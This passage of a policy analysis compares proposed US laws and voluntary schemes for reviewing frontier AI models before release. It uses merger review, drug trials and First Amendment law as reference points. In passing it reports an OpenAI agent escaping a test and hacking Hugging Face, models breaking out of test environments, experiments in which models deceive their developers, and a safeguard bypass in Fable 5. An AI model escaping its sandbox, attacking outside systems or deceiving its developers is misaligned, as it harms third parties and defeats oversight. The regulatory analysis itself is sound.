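In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules based on capability and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, and promised to support serious federal bills even if OpenAI would have written them differently. Lehane argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading developers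 now largely set their own rules. But the post referred readers to the June plan, under which CAISI cannot block a release.

Lehane also said that OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Within a week, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as a change for companies that had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government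 oversight.

The White House had considered a joint public-private body and drafted an executive order, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. In September its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources. More testing would help, but the change removes an important part of Hassabis's plan. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it, but a purely voluntary body could do little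 to a developer that ignored its findings or refused to join. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations.

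## Waiting periods and approval in bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main bills on frontier AI, none of which appears to require developers to give notice and then wait. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on outside assessors and let the government stop dangerous models. A 2024 bill came closest to requiring notice and a waiting period, but it never reached a vote.

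### The 2024 bill

On 19 December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could not have required developers to evaluate other risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

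The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 executive order, if they were general-purpose or designed for work in those five fields. A covered model also had to be "accessible to users in the United States". This was a drafting mistake, or at least a risk, because the main duties applied before release, when no user had access. Read literally, the bill did not cover a new model until it was too late to review it. A court would probably have included models that a developer was about to offer to Americans, but a company's lawyers could have argued otherwise.

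During training, a developer would have had to follow federal standards for red-team testing and protecting model weights, and report on how it applied them. It would not have had to notify the office before starting a training run. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report where the clusters are, and chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to check their foreign customers.

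The bill would have required the developer to run an evaluation designed by the office before release and submit the results with a written notification. The evaluation would have measured how much the model added to what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. A developer therefore could not have defended a dangerous model by showing that a rival's frontier model was equally dangerous. The office could have demanded further material, but the bill did not require it to run its own tests.

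The bill defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights, so Alder could have used Heron internally throughout February without notifying anyone.

### What a late review would have meant

The office could choose which notifications to review. It had to finish a review within 90 days of accepting the notification and tell the developer the result within another five days. If the office had accepted Alder's notification for Heron on 1 March, it would have had to finish the review by 29 May and tell Alder the result by 3 June.

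The office could prohibit deployment without a judge's agreement if it found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security in any of the five fields. Alder could then have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary, with a 90-day limit in either case. The bill had no procedure of its own for court challenges, but general administrative law usually lets a company challenge a final agency decision in court.

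The bill did not prohibit developers from releasing a model during the 90-day review, so it did not require them to wait. Deployment became unlawful only once the office had prohibited it. Alder could have filed on 1 March and released Heron on 2 March, leaving the office to review a model already in public use. The sponsors presumably meant developers to wait, since they called the procedure a "pre-deployment review". The bill allowed but did not require the Commerce Secretary to set timelines by regulation, which might have closed the gap.

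If the office did not respond, the developer could proceed. It is less clear what would have happened if the office had started a review but finished it late. The bill did not end the power to prohibit a model at day 90, and American courts are often reluctant to take away an agency's power because it missed a deadline, unless the statute expressly does so. If Alder had released Heron on day 91, the office might still have prohibited it on day 120.

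A company that broke the rules faced a fine of up to $1 million a day, nearly 19 times the 2025 maximum for violating the merger rules. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. But the office could begin a review only after a notification or a request for a second review, so if somebody had found a way around Heron's safeguards a year after release, the office would have had no obvious way to act.

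The bill would have authorised $50 million for the office, five times CAISI's yearly allocation, and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after Romney introduced it.

### The three current bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in who would test the models and what a developer would need before release.

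| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Main condition for release | The regulator's approval | Government testing and compliance with federal standards | No approval and no binding federal safety standard |
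| If the regulator is silent | The developer may not release | Depends on whether testing is finished | The developer may release |
| Power to stop a model | Refusal of approval | Blocking and emergency orders | Blocking of dangerous models |
| Type of rule | Approval | Mandatory standards with a stop power | Outside assessment with a stop power |
| Republican sponsor | None | Celeste Maloy | None |
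| Stage in early December | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised version of a July bill |

### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a regulator could keep a model off the market by doing nothing. Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for the decision. A deadline might not help much, as with EPA's chemical reviews, unless the bill also let the developer proceed when the regulator missed it.

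Using private verification organisations could add another queue. If one of them needed six weeks to test Heron and the regulator then needed four more to decide, Alder would wait ten weeks. A larger budget for the regulator would shorten only the last four.

Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could at least settle which companies need permission, and the MONITOR Act would give officials an explicit power to deny it.

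In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) gave the reasons for legislating in September. Schiff wrote that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake while researchers were losing control of AI agents. Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring them at every company.

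The main objection to the MONITOR Act is one that OpenAI raised during the GPT-5.6 preview, when it said such a process should not become the long-term default. The bill would make both the permission requirement and the resulting delay permanent.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Under the proposal, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

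Unlike S. 5616, this draft would let evaluators examine Heron before Alder's engineers began using it in February. Advocacy organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen requested similar measures in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted binding standards written by the government and closer examination of models before companies deployed them internally or externally.

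The draft has less need for a filing and a waiting period because evaluators already working at the company would know that a model was coming. It is less clear what would happen if they said nothing. The Secretary can block a model, which suggests that one that meets the standards could go ahead if the Secretary did nothing. However, the testing is supposed to happen before deployment. If a developer had to wait for the evaluators to finish, a shortage of evaluators would delay models just as it would under an approval rule.

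The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly companies develop more capable models. CAISI could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A rule about releases could not prevent such research, because a company can automate its research without releasing anything.

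Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. This could matter in cases like the one in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The agent was not on the market, so a review before public release would not have caught it, but Hugging Face might have had a claim for the damage.

The sponsors give somewhat different reasons for the bill. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and wants states such as Utah to remain free to set their own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts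 and the relevant committees. According to the release, the bill would include civil penalties for violations, due process for companies, and emergency authority limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its delayed start. The Secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only 18 months after the president signed the bill. If that happened on 1 March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. At the pace Neil Chilson described in the spring, six models in three months, developers would release about 36 models in the meantime.

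Some delay is unavoidable, because the government would have to write standards and hire people who can test frontier models. A duty to notify officials before a release requires much less preparation. The sponsors could start that duty early and add a short wait, so that officials could use the emergency power before a model was public.

### The FRONTIER Act before and after its revision

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It was based on part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to the post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

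The July text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. Many duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. If Birch, the start-up from the earlier example, kept its revenue at $50 million and its AI spending at $300 million a year, it would spend $900 million in three years, $100 million less than the minimum for a "large" developer.

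The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That is a serious flaw, because officials would have to go back to Congress to cover dangerous models trained with less compute or money.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance each year. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. For very large developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could pass with a higher level of risk.

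Alder would not have needed permission to release Heron. The government's main way to stop the release would have been an emergency order. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the Commerce Secretary could have used such orders to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company that made it.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, which supports the July bill, approves of limiting the department to cases of "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase more loosely than it sounds, to cover any "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. A present risk qualifies even if the harm is not close. If Heron could help someone build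 a devastating cyberweapon, officials could argue that the risk existed from the day Alder finished training it.

The definition might also have made it harder for Anthropic to defend Fable 5 by showing that other models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes risks from publicly accessible information only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic could still have argued that help from a widely available model was "publicly available" under another part of the definition, and a court might have had to decide which part mattered more.

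Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a related objection to the proposals that California and members of Congress put forward in November, which depend on somebody recognising an imminent catastrophe but don't settle what evidence would justify a shutdown. A vague standard lets officials respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but it also lets them stop a model on weak evidence. A short expiry date and quick court review would make such a standard easier to accept.

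Industry objections have focused more on audits. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the auditing rules in the draft behind the FRONTIER Act could expose trade secrets. That draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. The concern about trade secrets applies even more strongly to the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would work inside the company.

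Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, whereas the July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, welcomed uniform rules in place of 50 different state laws, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it was harmful overall because it overrode state laws so broadly.

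The revision therefore weakens Bullock's objection considerably, but it gives up the uniformity that Peters wanted. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The revised bill keeps the verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would delay an ordinary release less than either of the other two current bills.

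### Prospects in Congress

All three proposals, like S. 5616, will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors who want to continue will then have to introduce their bills again. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed H.R. 9925, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Senate negotiators have also worked on a separate bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but override state AI laws. The reported sponsors were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described Thune and Klobuchar as still a long way from a deal.

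Emergency stop powers seem to have the broadest support. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

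Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help Schiff, Trahan and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors get hearings. Their bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In May, Trump balked at even a voluntary 90-day window, so the MONITOR Act would probably be the hardest of the three for him to accept.

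## Where the merger analogy holds and where it fails

The argument for copying merger review has six premises. A merger is hard to undo, so officials should see it before it happens. It happens once, on a known date, so companies can tell when to file. The law sets a test that officials can apply, and the filing contains most of the evidence they need. Few deals need a long review, so a short first waiting period is usually enough. If the agency and the companies still disagree, a court decides. These premises describe mergers fairly well. For frontier models, some hold only in part and others fail, though supporters of a notice-and-wait rule have an answer to each failure.

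### Undoing a release

Releasing downloadable weights is even harder to undo than a merger. A court can break up a merged company, even if it does so badly, but it can't retrieve a file that people all over the world have copied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still help only at the right chokepoints.

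A developer can withdraw a model that it serves through an interface. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on the evening it received the government's directive. A legislature could therefore limit the waiting period to releases that nobody can withdraw. It could take its terms from a draft statute by Ball, the former White House adviser, which distinguishes releasing weights, releasing them with the code and training data under an open-source licence, serving a model from the developer's computers, and putting it on users' devices.

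But people keep what they got from a model before it was withdrawn. If a criminal uses Heron on its first day to write attack code, they still have the code after Alder switches Heron off. This is a strong argument for reviewing even an interface release when the danger is hacking or biological weapons, where one good answer may be enough to cause harm. The argument is weaker for harms that build up over months of use, because officials have time to notice them and act.

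### One date or many

A merger closes on one day, whereas Alder might use Heron internally in February, show it to partners in March, release it to the public in April and change it every few weeks after that. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask what counts as a new model when developers can fine-tune and combine the ones they already have. Requiring developers to file for every minor tweak would be unworkable, but a narrower definition of a new model could easily miss important changes.

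A developer can also make a system more capable without changing the model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has longer to work. Suppose Alder files notice for its model Heron, waits, and releases it on 31 March. In May it gives Heron ten times as long to work on each request, and in June it lets a hundred copies of Heron divide up a task. The weights are the same ones officials tested in March, but Heron may now be able to break into systems it could not break into then. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes the related point that legislators wrote nearly every major AI regulation on the assumption that capability gains come mainly from ever larger pretraining runs (the first stage of training, on a vast body of data), and that recent developments had undermined that assumption.

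Regulators could require the filing before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that a frontier training run is long and expensive and follows extensive planning and internal checks, so the developer knows well ahead when it will start. Regulators could also define how large a change makes a new model. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Merger law has borderline cases too, such as reverse acquihires, and the agencies manage without a perfect definition.

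These answers work for big training runs and launches, but they don't address what Alder did in May and June, which involved no training.

### The missing test

An antitrust official asks whether a merger may substantially lessen competition, and courts have been interpreting that standard since 1914. Officials have no comparable body of law for deciding when the risk from a model is unacceptable. Commenting on OpenAI's plan in June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions to do the assessing had mostly not been built yet. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that another group, Protect Democracy, went to court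 to enforce its request for information about the White House framework.

An agency would find it hard to write a test quickly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the agency would have to support its criteria with evidence, apply them consistently and give a reasonable basis for failing a model, or a court could strike them down as arbitrary. A significant federal rule can also spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment and up to 90 more days in a second review. Those steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. At this spring's pace of about two models a month, developers would release 14 to 16 models in that time. Congress can exempt an agency from most of these steps and probably should do so for AI.

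The best defence of the analogy here is that the merger test was vague when Congress wrote it, and agencies and courts worked out its meaning case by case. Congress could do the same for AI by writing a broad definition and letting an agency issue and update a detailed one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this combination as common. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set numerical thresholds for the casualties and damage that would count as catastrophic.

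Those numbers define the harm, but an official would still have to judge whether Heron makes it likely. That seems feasible for hacking, since a tester can have Heron attack real software and count the successes. It is much harder for deception. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers disagree about whether experiments in which models deceive their developers are a fair guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. A first statute would be easier to defend if officials could object only on the basis of dangers they can measure, but it would then leave out some of the dangers people fear most.

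### Who has the evidence

When Corrin agreed to buy Dunmore, the two companies already had the sales figures, the contracts and the memos explaining why they wanted the deal, and the agency learned what they knew by demanding documents. Alder, however, may not know what Heron can do. If nobody at Alder has looked for a particular danger, officials could read all the company's documents and learn nothing about it. Anthropic could not have filed a description of the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, because the people testing the model before release had missed it.

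A legislature can partly repair this by requiring the developer to produce the evidence before filing, as the FDA requires of drug trial sponsors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases regulators require for nuclear power plants. Officials would then use the waiting period to check Alder's work and try a few attacks of their own.

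A filing requirement works only if it has the right trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous property brings a developer under the rules, the developer has a reason not to investigate or disclose it. If the trigger is instead the amount of compute or money spent, Alder gains nothing by not investigating. It could still choose tests that it expected Heron to pass, so officials would need enough access to run different ones.

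### Too few filings to sort

The antitrust agencies receive about 2,000 filings a year and investigate about 2% of them in depth. Letting the rest go ahead by default saves much work and delay. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the AI frontier. Two models a month would mean 24 filings a year, and if the merger rate applied, the regulator would open an in-depth investigation about once every two years. But most of the filings would probably deserve one, because a rule limited to frontier models selects those whose abilities nobody has seen before.

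Defenders of the analogy can reply that with only 24 models a year, an office could plan to test every one, and a deadline would stop it from putting off the work. That is right if Congress pays for enough testers. But the waiting period would then serve a different purpose than it does in merger review, giving officials time to examine every model fully rather than time to pick out the suspicious cases. A regulator that let one of 24 frontier models through unexamined would also have a much weaker excuse than one that passed over a harmless merger.

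The number of filings also depends on what the law treats as a new model. If every notable update needed a filing, Alder alone might file monthly. Most filings would then be routine, and sorting them as the antitrust agencies do would make sense again.

### What a court would add

If an antitrust agency still wants to stop a merger after the waiting period ends, it has to persuade a federal judge. Plaintiffs are already asking judges to restrain AI companies, although no federal statute defines when a model is too dangerous. In September, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In November, four nonprofits asked a court to freeze frontier development at five companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies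 to Freeze Development*).

In court, the government has to produce evidence, and the company can answer it. In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in one case from its dispute with the Pentagon. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, treats the decision as a lesson for officials who accuse businesses of being security threats on flimsy grounds. Judges don't always demand so much evidence when the government cites national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which Mark and Scher discuss, the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

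Speed is a more practical worry, because a case that ran for a year would end after the model in question was obsolete. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that somebody had sued the government by 24 June over the restrictions on Anthropic's new models, and the Commerce Department lifted them six days later. A statute could deal with the delay through short emergency orders and fast hearings, as ARI's plan does. The subject isn't too technical for judges, who already rely on expert witnesses for the economics in merger cases. But judges can't supply the missing test, and until Congress says what makes a risk unacceptable, neither side knows what it has to prove.

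### Free speech and the compulsory wait

Merger review delays a transaction, but a rule that made Alder hold back Heron might also delay speech, because Heron produces text and people might regard the model itself as a kind of publication. American courts presume that a government order forbidding speech in advance, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment. In a June post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball wrote that the most important legal questions in AI "right now all relate to the First Amendment" and called for lawsuits to establish that creating and using frontier AI is protected expression.

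American law usually punishes unlawful speech, such as defamation, after it occurs. In an Encode article, Adam Thierer suggests that government oversight of model releases could conflict with that principle. The article also gives the counterargument that waiting until harm occurs could mean waiting for a catastrophe.

Much depends on what a court thinks the government is restraining. Code has the longest legal history. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program, and the State Department refused him permission under its export rules. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that both his paper and his source code, which people can read, were speech. On appeal the Ninth Circuit declined to say the same of object code, which only machines read, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not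 Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) apply the "code is speech" principle to the export controls on Fable 5, which they consider especially suspect because the government imposed them without clear and fair standards.

Weights are harder to classify. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, because they instruct a machine and engineers don't discuss them number by number. The law scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue similarly in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes the weights or can read them. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, answers that nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either, and photographs are speech. Paradis views a language model as a compilation of other people's speech, curated through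 editorial judgment. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

Paradis gives a model's algorithms less protection than its weights because algorithms mostly tell a machine how to do something, while Mark and Scher give algorithms more protection than weights because engineers write and discuss algorithms.

The argument about curation would be strong against a law that told Alder which news to train on. It seems weaker against a wait that applies because Heron can break into computers, whatever news it was trained on. Courts may still disagree, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. That would be a problem for supporters of advance review, because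 posting weights for anyone to download is the kind of release that nobody can undo, and also the kind that most resembles publishing.

Commentators also disagree about how far the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) dismisses the idea that "words strung together" might not be speech. Salib and his co-authors reply that a chatbot can describe the mating habits of a beetle that the chatbot's engineers have never heard of, so the description is hardly the engineers' message. In a separate law review article, Salib groups outputs with things like listening and loudspeakers, which get some protection but less than speech itself. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, as an amplified form of that person's speech.

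### What courts would demand of a waiting rule

If courts find that some part of a model is speech, they will have to decide how closely to examine the rule. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs only an important interest and a rule that reasonably fits it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules that depend on the content of speech and intermediate scrutiny to rules that don't. Testing whether Heron will write attack code requires examining the content of its output, so a judge could apply either standard.

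A law can pass even the strict test, as one did in *Holder*, a case about terrorist groups. Mark and Scher think a rule against models that help people make biological weapons would fit that precedent well, but that courts might find loss of control over AI too abstract a risk.

They also distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. The classic kind is an outright ban on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government lost because it could not show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It met that standard in 1979, when a district judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The second kind is a licensing system, an administrative restraint that courts can accept if it has four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a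 court, and a burden of proof on the government.

The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship. The Supreme Court held that a censor must either license a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it, and must prove its case there. An antitrust agency is in a very similar position at the end of a waiting period. The merger model therefore fits the constitutional law well, even though it fits the technical facts about AI rather badly. An approval rule with no deadline, under which Heron stays off the market until the government approves it, would be much harder to defend if courts treated models as speech.

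Clear standards are the requirement a notice-and-wait rule might fail, since nobody has agreed on a measure of unacceptable risk. Salib and his co-authors note that officials could lose even under the lighter test, for example by rejecting every safety certification unread or setting a standard no model could meet. The Supreme Court has excused some content-neutral permit systems, such as one for events in Chicago's parks, from the *Freedman* procedure, but a legislature shouldn't count on that. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. That is sound advice, because the safeguards add little burden if courts later decide that weights are not speech, and they may save the statute if courts decide that they are.

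The filing raises a separate problem, because a law that makes a company publish information compels speech. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The paper advises legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. The Ninth Circuit had earlier blocked another California law partly because it made online businesses give opinions on the risk that children would see harmful content. By that logic, Alder would have little ground to object to reporting Heron's test scores, but more ground to object to publishing an essay on whether Heron endangers society. A confidential filing would probably be legally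 safer than a public one, though it would still be compelled.

### Attaching the duty to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid having to define a new model by regulating companies instead. American law already treats banks and insurers largely this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can quickly make a safe product dangerous. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so drug law can regulate each product separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. Some of its risks don't come from any particular model, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

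Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, but they sketch a disclosure rule. A covered developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

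Their sketch has no waiting period, but a legislature could add one for the major decisions. Suppose Alder spends $3 billion a year on research. The table compares such a rule with one that requires notice and a wait only before a new model's public release.

| What Alder does | Rule attached to model releases | Rule attached to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lets its engineers use Heron in February | No notice | Notice and a wait, if the added risk is substantial |
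| Releases Heron on 31 March | Notice and a wait | Notice and a wait |
| Gives Heron ten times as long to work in May | No notice | Notice and a wait, if the gain is substantial |
| Fixes a minor fault | No notice | No separate notice |
| Finds a dangerous tendency in an unreleased model | No notice | Included in the next regular report |

The right-hand column depends on what counts as "substantial". Alder would have to decide whether a change was big enough to report, and it would often have a commercial reason to decide that it wasn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that capabilities and risks would remain hard to measure, but argue that this difficulty is inherent in the subject, whereas arguments about the boundaries of a model come from a badly chosen concept. They are right about a disclosure rule, where a wrong guess means a late report. If the rule also required a wait, the same mistake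 would make the release unlawful, so the regulator would need to publish examples or answer questions in advance.

A company might also try to avoid the rules by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts have long dealt with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and it would be easy to spot because so few companies develop frontier models.

The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Birch, the start-up with $300 million of AI spending a year, would fall outside the rule even if its model could do as much damage as Heron. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They mention a hybrid, in which training a single model with 10²⁶ operations, or with $100 million worth of compute, would bring the whole company under the rules. The hybrid would cover Birch,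 whose model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but not a later start-up that reached the same abilities with a tenth of the compute.

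## When the clock should start, how long it should run and what silence should mean

The table compares rules and proposals that a legislature could copy. For AI, the clock is any fixed period officials get before a release.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Start of the clock | Length | If the regulator is silent | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Mainly the deal's value | Filing | 30 days, longer after a second request | The companies may merge | Court order |
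| New chemicals before 2016 | A chemical not on EPA's inventory | Notice | 90 days, plus up to 90 | The company may start | An order the company could block, then a court |
| New chemicals since 2016 | The same | Notice that passes a completeness check | 90 days, plus up to 90, often overrun | The company may not start | EPA's own order |
| First US drug trials | A plan to test a new drug on people | FDA receives the application | 30 days | The sponsor may start | FDA's own order |
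| 2023 US order (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations | No clock | None | The developer may release | None |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No clock | None | The developer may release | The Commission can request withdrawal and fine a refusal |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No clock | None | The developer may release | Fines only |
| China's filing rules | Most public chatbots | Application | No limit; usually three to six months | The company may not launch | Withholding a filing number |
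| 2026 US order | Secret test of hacking ability | Government gets access | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The developer may release | None under the order |
| OpenAI's plan | Being among the most capable models | Not specified | Set by statute, with no figure given | The developer may release | None |
| Hassabis's plan, first stage | Benchmark scores | Developer shares the model | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The developer may release | None |
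| S. 5616 (2024 bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Office accepts the notification | 90 days, with no duty to wait | The developer may release | The office's own order |
| MONITOR Act | Being an advanced model | Not reported | No deadline reported | The developer may not release | Refusal of approval |

The rules for mergers and drug trials impose a compulsory wait, let the activity go ahead if the regulator says nothing, and give the regulator some way to object. The rules for chemicals did the same until 2016. None of the AI rules or proposals in the table has all three features. OpenAI's plan comes closest, but it would not let officials stop a release. A legislature therefore has no record of how the combination works for AI, and has to reason from what testers can learn about a model and how quickly.

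### What officials can know before training

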